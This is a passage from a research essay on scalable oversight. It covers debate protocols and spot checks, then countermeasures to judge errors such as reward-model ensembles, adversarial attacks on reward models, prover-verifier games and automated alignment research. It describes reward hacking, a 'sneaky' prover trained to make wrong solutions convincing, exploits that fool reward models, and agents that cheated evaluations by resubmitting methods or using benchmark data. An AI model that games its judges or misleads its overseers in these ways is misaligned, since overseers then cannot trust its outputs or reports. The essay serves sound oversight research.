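Suppose, for example, that a prover claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly find out that the claim is false by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and there is no known efficient way to find them. The prover divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic has to choose a range without knowing where the factors are, and the prover then splits that range into ten. After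 about 600 rounds they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor. A person correctly confirms this, and the prover wins.

The debate has ended with a false claim accepted, even though the judge made no mistake and both debaters knew the claim was false. Letting the critic win by saying there must be a flaw somewhere wouldn't help, because the critic could say the same about a long, correct argument.

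### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which the prover writes out the entire argument in steps that a person could check. The critic reads it and identifies one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An argument of 10,000 steps takes each debater roughly 10,000 steps of work, but the judge checks only one.

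This prevents obfuscation because the critic can find any flaw by checking the steps one at a time. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because the workload is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. However, it works only if there is an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. The argument about prime numbers would fail because nobody could write out a step for every possible factor.

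The paper also allows for random variation in human answers. In its example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude those with clear flaws. People may disagree about a study, so the prover estimates the share who would call it flawed, say 75%. The two debaters generate a random number together to decide whether the study counts as flawed in the argument. Neither can control the result if the other follows the rules. If the critic disputes the 75%, the judge asks many people, and the prover wins if its estimate was close enough.

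Small errors in these estimates could still add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a limit K on how sensitive the conclusion is:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in any human probability

Under this assumption, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority result of 101 independent debates would reduce the error rate to about 2%.

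The number of human answers required depends on K² and not directly on the length of the argument, but in the worst case K can grow with that length, which would remove the advantage. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol would require the judge to collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question and check that the prover's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the result. A practical version would need much smaller constants, which the proof doesn't cover.

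This protocol tolerates random error but not systematic error, because it treats the share of people who say yes as the truth. If 90% of people have the same misconception, the prover can win by correctly predicting that 90% will give the wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when people are wrong on some fixed set of questions.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

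Writing everything out gives up the main advantage of recursive debate. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* announced a protocol that restores it. An estimator replaces the critic and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one.

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives the probability that the claim is true.
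2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, the prover gains when it named the direction of the change correctly and loses when it named the wrong one.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with that one.
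5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator assigns the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 3. If it then picks a subclaim at random and claims that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Nine of the ten are true, so a prover that can't locate the flaw gains nothing on average.

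Now suppose all ten subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives the same figures. Its estimate for the main claim is completely wrong, yet an honest prover can gain only 0.1 by showing that one subclaim is true. If every subclaim splits into ten again, the estimator can give each new one a 99% chance, which is off by only one percentage point. After a few rounds, the estimator's errors are so small that the prover gains almost nothing by exposing them.

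The protocol therefore works only for arguments that don't depend too much on any single subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this condition ρ-stability. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρδ, so a small ρ means the argument is robust.

| What the claim requires | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 do | About 4 |
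| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | 50 |
| All 99 steps of an argument are correct | 99 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 supportive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, but in the other rows one error is enough. The available rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so catching the estimator late makes up for any earlier losses.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d rounds after the opening estimate:

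- Completeness: if the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the share of main questions that the prover answers correctly and η is a small allowance.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, a prover that is always right can earn 0.0039, whereas one that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0031 plus η, so honesty earns slightly more. Soundness doesn't require stability, so a dishonest prover can't benefit from a fragile argument. But the protocol will reject true claims that the prover can support only with fragile arguments.

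These guarantees cover only average performance, so the prover may still get away with a wrong answer to a particular question. To guarantee that the prover is right on 95% of questions in the example above, each completeness condition can fail on at most about one question in 25,600. The estimator may also need far more computing power than the prover. The proof's upper bound on that power contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^89 for 99, so the bound is useful only when q is very small. Trained models might need much less computing power than the bound allows.

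The main theorem in an earlier preprint was also wrong, because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it for the July 2026 version. This error is a good reason to value machine-checked proofs. The 2023 theorem about random human answers has been machine-checked, though with slightly different details.

### Rejecting fragile arguments immediately

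A later paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), describes a simpler protocol. The prover splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using the same quantity ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

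If the prover lies about the main claim in the example with 66 supportive studies, at least 17 of its 66 positive answers must be false, so checking one at random has about a one in four chance of finding a lie. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a dishonest prover, and about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. The full tree would contain nearly a million final questions.

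This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It applies to every question separately, and following the rules honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The critic doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, or to do the estimator's compute-intensive calculations.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses people only as a source of answers, because any such protocol needs a number of human judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d. Checking fragile arguments therefore takes many human judgements under any such protocol. To get around this limit, a protocol would need to use some known structure in human judgement, and Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could analyse human judgement the way one reads a program's code.

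All of this assumes that people judge the final subclaims correctly, and repeating the debate makes that assumption more important. If people wrongly reject 1% of true final claims, an honest prover has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. A developer could instead count how often the prover loses. If no human errors favour it, a dishonest prover loses at least 1.6% of debates, while an honest one loses about 1%, so telling them apart reliably would take several thousand debates. Counting losses wouldn't work if the prover put its false steps where people tend to accept them.

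### Allowing for systematic errors

Each of these protocols treats human judgement as the standard of truth. Irving argues that safety depends on whether the full argument would lead to a safe result, even with slight disturbances, if people could check all of it, and on whether training for debate produces such a result. Systematic bias can prevent the first condition from being met under any protocol. He is particularly concerned about plans to use scalable oversight for automated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

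His 2025 post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a protocol that could address some of this bias. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic can choose any set of questions up to that fraction and replace the human answers with any others.

This rule prevents false acceptances, though it may seem far too generous to the critic. If the prover's claim is false, the critic can choose exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers, so the prover loses, provided that correct human answers would have exposed the claim. If the claim is true, a dishonest critic can choose a different set and falsify the answers, so the prover needs an argument that would survive any choice. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, the prover wins exactly when some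 argument for its claim would survive wrong answers to any ε share of the questions.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can change ten answers. An argument based on a majority of 15 answers will fail even if all 15 support it, because the critic needs to change only eight. An argument based on a majority of 51 answers, of which 45 support it, will succeed because the critic would have to change 20. The protocol accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones, because a true claim needs a lot of redundant evidence to win.

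The post describes this equilibrium without a formal proof, though the reasoning is fairly simple. The outcome is less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, because a critic could then use only sets of questions that it can describe efficiently. Irving expects that something useful would still hold, "but not with confidence". The July 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate still lists systematic human errors as an area for improvement.

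### Which questions the error rate covers

The human error rate depends on which questions people judge. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, but trained debaters end 80% of their debates on questions from that 1%. People are then wrong on 80% of the final questions. Irving calls the ordinary questions the natural distribution and the debates' final questions the induced distribution.

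The critic's right to rewrite answers could help, but its effect depends on which distribution sets the limit.

| Assumed human error rate | What the critic can rewrite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of ordinary questions | Answers to any 1% of ordinary questions | The critic can correct every human error, but can also defeat true claims that rely on the same questions |
| 1% of ordinary questions | 1% of the final questions in debates | People are wrong on 80% of final questions and the critic can correct few of them, so false claims can win |
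| 80% of the final questions in debates | 80% of the final questions in debates | Hardly any true claim can win |

The first option is the most attractive, but it requires developers to know what counts as an ordinary question. The critic must also recognise human mistakes on questions that almost never come up outside debates. Developers could instead measure human error on the final questions, but this is difficult for the reasons given earlier.

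### Making the critic commit to a choice

Before the debate begins, the critic has to decide which answers to reject. Otherwise it could wait to see which answers helped the prover and then declare those wrong. But a rule that specifies which answers to reject for every possible question is too large to write down.

Irving's solution is to use a saved copy of the critic, which he calls Cliff, as the rule. Developers save the critic's state once it has seen the main question. They can ask Cliff whether it would reject the human answer to any question, then restore it to the saved state so that its next decision doesn't depend on the previous one. To check that Cliff rejects the human answers to at most a share ε of questions, they test it on a random sample. This takes little effort because nobody has to answer the sampled questions. In the debate that follows, the critic can change an answer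 only if Cliff rejects it.

The difficulty is that Cliff may need to work out in advance which of a huge number of human answers are wrong. Irving suggests making Cliff's choices gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how, because different branches of the argument can lead to overlapping questions.

Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the comments. He imagined replacing the human judge with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can tell whether any computer program will stop. The debate is about whether one program stops. Because ε applies equally to all possible programs, and the answers relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers, the critic can rewrite all the relevant answers. The prover could then win only when it could settle the question without the oracle, even though the oracle never makes mistakes.

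Dai wasn't sure how relevant this analogy was, and asked whether the critic chooses its set after seeing the main question, which it does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply addressed Dai's other question, about how to set ε, and didn't discuss the halting oracle.

The objection seems serious to me, because most human questions are also irrelevant to any particular debate. Making the critic choose its rewrites before it sees the question would force it to spread them over every possible topic, but an honest critic would then have to know people's mistakes on every topic in advance. Measuring ε on the questions that come up in debates would also prevent the critic from rewriting everything relevant, but this brings back the 80% error rate.

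### Spot checks without an opponent

Another way to avoid Dai's objection is to count errors only among the questions used in a particular argument. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) do this in *How to Avoid Debate* for calculations that are specified in advance and rely on human judgement at certain points. They call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of those human answers are wrong.

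This lets a judge check a single prover without an honest opponent. The prover supplies all the answers it claims people would give. If the calculation tolerates errors in 1% of answers, a false result requires more than 1% of the prover's answers to be false. A judge who compares 300 random answers with real human judgements would therefore find a false one about 95% of the time. The full protocol also checks that the prover did the calculation properly and didn't change its answers after learning which ones the judge would inspect.

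The distribution problem is smaller here because the prover can't freely choose the questions. If people are systematically wrong on less than a fraction ε of the questions in the calculation, the result is still correct. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would help with random errors and misleading wording, but not with a misconception that most people share.

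A proof also shows that no such method works efficiently for every calculation. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Someone must also write down the calculation in advance, which may be possible for reviewing a contract but is much harder for deciding whether a new AI system is safe.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes these checks more efficient by restoring the prover to a saved state before each question, as Irving does with Cliff. The prover then has no record of earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. The guarantee fails if the prover can store notes somewhere that survives the reset, and Cliff presumably has the same weakness.

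A small experiment replaced human judgement with a simple image classifier that guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The largest calculation used about 67 million of the classifier's answers, but the judge needed to check only about 76 of them and took an eighth of the time the full calculation would have required. The chance of accepting a false result was about one in a trillion.

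Checking a random sample of 76 answers can be that reliable only if roughly 30% of the answers must be wrong to make the result false. If 1% were enough, the same reliability would take about 2,800 checks. The experiment shows that the method can save work on suitable calculations, but it didn't involve people or language models.

### From proofs to training

The papers that introduced doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the simpler 2026 protocol report no experiments with language models or human judges. Empirical work has mostly tested ordinary debate. For example, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares ordinary debate with a form of mediation on expert-level questions.

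The biggest untested assumption is that training will find the strategies that the theorems describe. The proof for prover-estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists by building it in steps, each of which requires the true answers. Developers wouldn't have those answers, so they would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces a strong response to its current strategy.

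They also suggest that developers could tell from the prover's average reward whether training has succeeded, since a prover that often answers incorrectly can't match the reward an honest one can guarantee. But this limit applies only if the estimator is good enough. A dishonest prover could earn just as much against a badly trained estimator, and developers couldn't tell from the reward alone whether their prover was honest.

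## Ways to shrink the exploitable errors

Error-tolerant debate is designed to limit the damage from judges' mistakes. Developers can also try to remove the mistakes, but a remedy for one kind of error may do nothing about another. For example, extra raters can't correct a misconception they all share, and retraining a judge on its known mistakes won't help with the ones nobody has found.

### More judgements and more time

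Collecting more verdicts removes only random errors, which may be a small part of the total. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, replacing one person's verdict with the majority verdict of about five people removed only about a fifth of the error.

AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* suggests several ways to get more accurate judgments from the same raters. Developers could give more weight to confident verdicts, let raters discuss an item before they decide, or give them more time. AISI poses these as open questions and reports no measured effects. Weighting by confidence helps if one rater knows the answer and two are guessing, but it makes the result worse if two raters share a misconception and are also the most confident.

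More time helps raters who are rushed or careless, but a rater who spends five minutes on each item instead of one produces a fifth as much training data. More time also doesn't fix one-sided research, like that of the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* who grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

### Ensembles of reward models

A second judge can correct a systematic error only if it doesn't make the same one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested whether very small differences between judges are enough. They trained five reward models on identical data and varied only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and the starting values of the layer that produces the score.

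They tried three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement (a constant λ times the variance of the scores). The invented scores below show how the three rules differ when λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
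| Bad answer that fools one reward model | 9, 2, 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 1 | −1.6 |
| Bad answer that fools all five | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average ranks the answer that fools one reward model above the good answer. The other two rules avoid this mistake, but none of the three rejects the answer that fools all five models.

Coste and colleagues used much the same set-up as Gao and colleagues, treating a large reward model's scores as the true quality. They also tested with 25% of the labels wrong, because human annotators disagree about that often. With best-of-n, they saw no over-optimisation up to n = 12,500 under the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty. True quality ended about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The plain average did lead to over-optimisation on noisy labels.

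Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. Both cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, which didn't noticeably reduce quality. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced quality significantly.

The last row of the table is probably the main reason that ensembles don't finish the job. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same data have many of the same gaps, and a long training run can find an answer that exploits all of them at once. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, review several such studies, including one by Eisenstein and colleagues from 2023, and conclude that ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it. (Reward hacking means raising the reward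 without doing the task better.)

Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with true quality for ordinary answers (−0.05), but had a correlation of −0.70 for answers designed to exploit one of the models. A penalty for disagreement may therefore add mostly noise until the overseen model begins to exploit the judge.

*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the compute needed for an ensemble by giving a single reward model three output layers in place of three separate reward models. It reports about the same true quality as a full ensemble, with one pass through the training data instead of three. But the three outputs share almost the whole network, so there is little reason to expect fewer shared errors. Combining models from different companies might reduce shared errors more, although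 those models also make many of the same mistakes.

### Training the judge on its own failures

Developers can also search for the judge's errors and train them away. Bukharin and colleagues did this by training an attacker, a language model whose reward is

R₁ − λR₂

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ the score from a second one. The attacker earns this reward only if R₁ is higher than for a typical answer to the same question. λ is well above 1, so the attacker looks for answers that the first reward model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

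The attacker targeted three of the best reward models of the time. Human annotators then compared the attacker's answers with ordinary ones that had received lower scores. An attack succeeded if the annotators thought the attacker's answer was worse.

| Reward model | Example of what it overrated | Attacks that succeeded, human verdict | Attacks that succeeded, verdict of Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
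| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeat the question | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Answers without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

The middle row suggests that an AI judge may be unreliable for measuring a repair. Llama 405B confirmed less than a third as many failures as people did, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks sometimes fooled the AI judges too.

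Researchers repaired a reward model by adding about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with the attacker's answer marked as the worse one, and retraining it from scratch. This needed no new human labels. After two rounds the attack stopped working. Language models could then be trained against the repaired reward model two to three times as long before reward hacking set in, though this took about three times as much compute.

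In a synthetic test, the repair did little to improve the best quality that training reached and mostly delayed the decline. It also raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, only from 83.3% to 84.0%. A developer choosing between the reward models with and without the repair by that score would hardly notice a large difference in how easily training can exploit them.

The method misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate, since the attacker looks for answers on which the two models disagree. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike. Exploits may also remain even though one attacker failed after two rounds.

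A newer study, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), combined several kinds of adversarial training to harden reward models. Models trained against these reward models drifted less from their starting point than models trained against an ordinary one, and an AI judge preferred their answers. Given what happened with Llama 405B, repeating the comparison with human judges would be useful.

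### Prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the overseen model as well as the judge, rewarding the model for answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems.

They trained one strong model, the prover, to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a weaker model, the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. Each round had three steps:

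1. The researchers trained a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in both roles against this verifier, typically until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones.
3. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began again from the original models.

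So a trick that worked in one round became training data for the next verifier, and the sneaky prover had to find another. Finding one generally took longer each round. After the first round, none of three types of attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power. When it had a thousandth, two of the three still succeeded until the fifth round.

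Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect the second result occurred because a prover can easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, but they don't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether the solutions were easier for people to check, giving contractors 45 seconds per solution. Training a model only for correct answers had made its solutions long and eventually almost unreadable, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging these as judging less optimised solutions. In the prover-verifier game, by contrast, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds.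 By the end they did as well as on the original model's solutions, although the prover had become much better at mathematics.

The game improved accuracy about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for training for correct answers alone.

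A developer who trained a model this way would also train it to mislead people, because the two provers are one model with different prompts. In a pilot study with design flaws, people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors over the rounds. The game also requires the true answer to every training problem. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility will carry over to problems without known answers, but they didn't test this.

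Kim and Lee try to avoid the legibility tax by splitting the work. They first train a solver only for correct answers, then train a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier can check. The translator has to keep the solver's answer, and did so 99.8% of the time. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the combined system on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. That version did far worse relative to its solver than OpenAI's had, so the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Kim and Lee suggest that their version may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

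The solver is still wrong on 43% of problems, and the translator has to write up those answers too. The paper's reward formula gives any below-average write-up −2, but an above-average write-up of a wrong answer gets about −1.7 at worst. So the translator still earns more by making a wrong answer fairly convincing than by making it unconvincing. Kim and Lee did not test the write-ups on people, so nobody knows whether people can spot the wrong ones.

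### Refreshing the labels

A reward model learns from judgements of the overseen model's earlier answers, which become less typical as training proceeds. To refresh the labels, developers periodically pause training, collect judgements of the model's current answers, and retrain the reward model on them before continuing.

This works best on exploits that have begun to spread. In the earlier example of a judge that accepts every wrong answer of one recognisable type, a fresh sample of 100 answers would contain about two of that type at the beginning and about 50 later. By then, far more of the training has gone in the wrong direction, so frequent small samples seem better than one large one.

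Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar procedure in a version of their game without roles. They trained the prover only to get high scores from the verifier until its accuracy fell below 20%, then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the verifier's training data and repeated the process. Over-optimisation generally began later with each round. However, the verifiers didn't always become more robust to other kinds of attack, and a flawed pilot study found no significant change in how well people judged the solutions.

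The new labels in that experiment came from known answers. New labels from humans could contain the same mistakes that the overseen model has learned to exploit. In the story experiment by Wen and colleagues, new labels from the human judges would have trained the reward model to score most of the misleading answers as good. The people who provide new labels therefore need an advantage over the original raters, such as more expertise or access to the full text.

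Such people are expensive, so it matters which answers they see. Anthropic proposes running an anomaly detector alongside an ordinary monitor, having people label the unusual inputs the detector flags, and using those labels to improve the monitor. Disagreement between reward models might also be a good way to choose which answers to show people, because it tracked poor quality well in Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial examples.

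### Using what the overseen model knows

Fresh labels help only if somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Where nobody can, the overseen model may still contain information that its answer is wrong. Anthropic hopes that honest answers have some common structure, which would let researchers identify what a model represents as true without knowing the truth themselves.

One way to look for it is to read the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while it processes text. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise a property such as whether the model is writing insecure code. Activations reflect the model's reasoning, and Anthropic thinks a model would have difficulty controlling them. The main danger is that a probe trained on artificial examples will fail on bad outputs the model produces by itself. Anthropic sees "signs of life" in this work but considers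 it too unreliable for production systems, and gives no failure rates.

Measuring a probe's failure rate is difficult for the same reason that it is difficult to tell a direct translator from a human simulator. If people can correctly answer every question used to train the probe, it may have learned to detect either what is true or what people believe, because the two match on all of those questions. To distinguish them, the test has to include questions that people get wrong but researchers can settle some other way.

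Developers can also train a model to be honest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports training methods that made small models less likely to say, under pressure, something they know to be false. The best method against this kind of deception reduced it in a model with 2 billion parameters and in one 4.5 times as large. It also worked in multi-turn conversations that were not used to choose the method.

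Even perfect honesty would leave the model's sincere mistakes. Suppose a judge approves 100 wrong answers and the model knows that 60 of them are wrong. Honesty would remove those 60 but leave the other 40, which the model and the judge both believe are right. A probe loses some of its value if developers reward the model for passing it, because training can then teach the model to fool the probe as well as the judge.

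### Testbeds with a deliberately flawed signal

Anthropic proposes testing such methods in an artificial setting. Researchers would train a student model M on a reward signal R that differs from the true signal R* through systematic errors M can predict. A successful method would use M's knowledge to build a new signal, R′, that is closer to R* than R was. The researchers know R*, so they can measure the improvement, but they must hide R* from the method.

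Wen and colleagues' programming experiment already has most of what this measurement needs. The full test suite can serve as R* and the two easiest tests as R, which accepts many faulty programs. A researcher could then ask the trained model which of its programs it expects to fail, or look for the answer in its activations, and count how many of R's false acceptances this reveals. If R wrongly accepts 200 programs and R′ wrongly accepts 80, the method has removed 60% of the false acceptances. The researcher should also do a second training run against R′, since it may have exploitable errors that R didn't.

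A success here might not carry over to natural errors, because a designed flaw is likely to be simpler than a real human bias. Similarly, Mahmud's artificial bugs were easier to spot than real ones.

### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied spot checks without an opponent) combined several of these ideas. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again.

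An agent that makes hundreds of attempts to raise a score is a strong adversary for whatever produces it. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each method on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting the flaws of one benchmark. When the researchers let agents optimise for a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

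They also hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas in response to a score, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this biases the agents' figure upwards and don't treat it as a direct comparison.

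People chose the benchmarks, but AI did most of the checking. Before training, one Claude Opus 4.8 monitor read the code for each method and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. Another compared the code with the agent's written description. After the runs, a further monitor searched the records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. Claude Opus 4.8 was both researcher and reviewer, which is a concern because AI judges tend to be lenient towards models that make mistakes like their own.

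The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). If they missed half of the cases, the true rate would be nearly 5%. Planting known cases of cheating among the records would give an estimate of how many the monitors miss. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anyone who can resubmit and keep the best result can exploit random error this way. Rescoring the leading methods with fresh samples would remove most of this advantage.

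The study also includes a test closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours finding training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri score used to report the result, so this test lacks the independent check that the main experiments had.

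Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance decide whether a method works. That argument is reasonable for failures people already know how to measure, but without a benchmark, agents have nothing to optimise and reviewers have nothing to check. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about automated research that looks convincing but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had succeeded, whereas they would know they had failed if the research simply found no solution.

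### The countermeasures side by side

| Countermeasure | Errors it acts on | Best measured effect | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More judgements per item | Random errors | Human error on fact-checking fell from 24.9% to 19.4% with about five people | Misconceptions that the judges share |
| Ensemble of reward models | Errors that at least one member avoids | No over-optimisation seen in best-of-n up to n = 12,500 | Answers that fool every member |
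| Training the judge on attacks | Exploits that an attacker can find | Two to three times as much training before reward hacking | Undiscovered exploits; three times the computing cost |
| Prover-verifier game | Convincing but wrong solutions, and correct ones that are hard to check | People judged solutions as well as the original model's, despite the prover's higher accuracy | Half of the accuracy gain lost; needs true answers |
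| Separate solver and translator | The same, without the loss of accuracy | 56.9% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone | No test with people |
| Refreshing labels | Errors on new kinds of answer | Over-optimisation generally began later each round, using known answers | Mistakes made by the people who supply the labels |
| Honesty training | Wrong answers that the model knows are wrong | Less deception in a small model and in one 4.5 times as large | Sincere mistakes |
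| Probes on internal states | Wrong answers that the model knows are wrong | No failure rate from Anthropic | May fail on the model's own outputs; exploitable if used in training |
| Several benchmarks and a hidden one | Flaws specific to one benchmark | Improvement on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures | Failures that nobody has a benchmark for |

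## How to decide whether the remaining error is acceptable

None of these countermeasures removes every error, so a developer has to decide whether to use a model despite the errors that remain. That decision depends on more than the error rate, because a rate of 1% might be excellent for a model that suggests experiments but unacceptable for one that can delete a company's backups.

### Low stakes and high stakes

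Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the model's average behaviour over a long period then matters, and developers can keep retraining it on the decisions it actually faces. If it starts to behave badly, retraining changes its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. This works only if AI systems cannot corrupt the training process quickly or seize control of resources. In a high-stakes setting, a single error can cause irreversible harm before developers can retrain the model.

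Christiano's formal version uses three quantities. ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is roughly how many decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results, and T is the total number of decisions. (This ρ is unrelated to the measure of fragile arguments in debate.) The goal is to lose no more than about

ρk√T

compared with a model that always acts as intended. Suppose ρ is $10 and k is 100. Ignoring a constant factor, the limit is $1 million over a million decisions, or $1 each, and $10 million over 100 million decisions, or 10 cents each. But if one decision could destroy the company, ρ is the value of the whole company and the limit guarantees nothing. The proof also covers only a simpler class of training problems than neural networks pose, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

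Errors can still be dangerous when the stakes of each decision are low. Christiano describes a world in which every big change takes thousands of small steps, and things get steadily worse because people don't understand any of the steps. One commenter on his post argued that current techniques are good enough to say the low-stakes problem is solved. That seems premature for work people can't judge, since training models on human judgement has made them better at getting wrong answers approved without making them more accurate.

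### AISI's safety case for a model trained by debate

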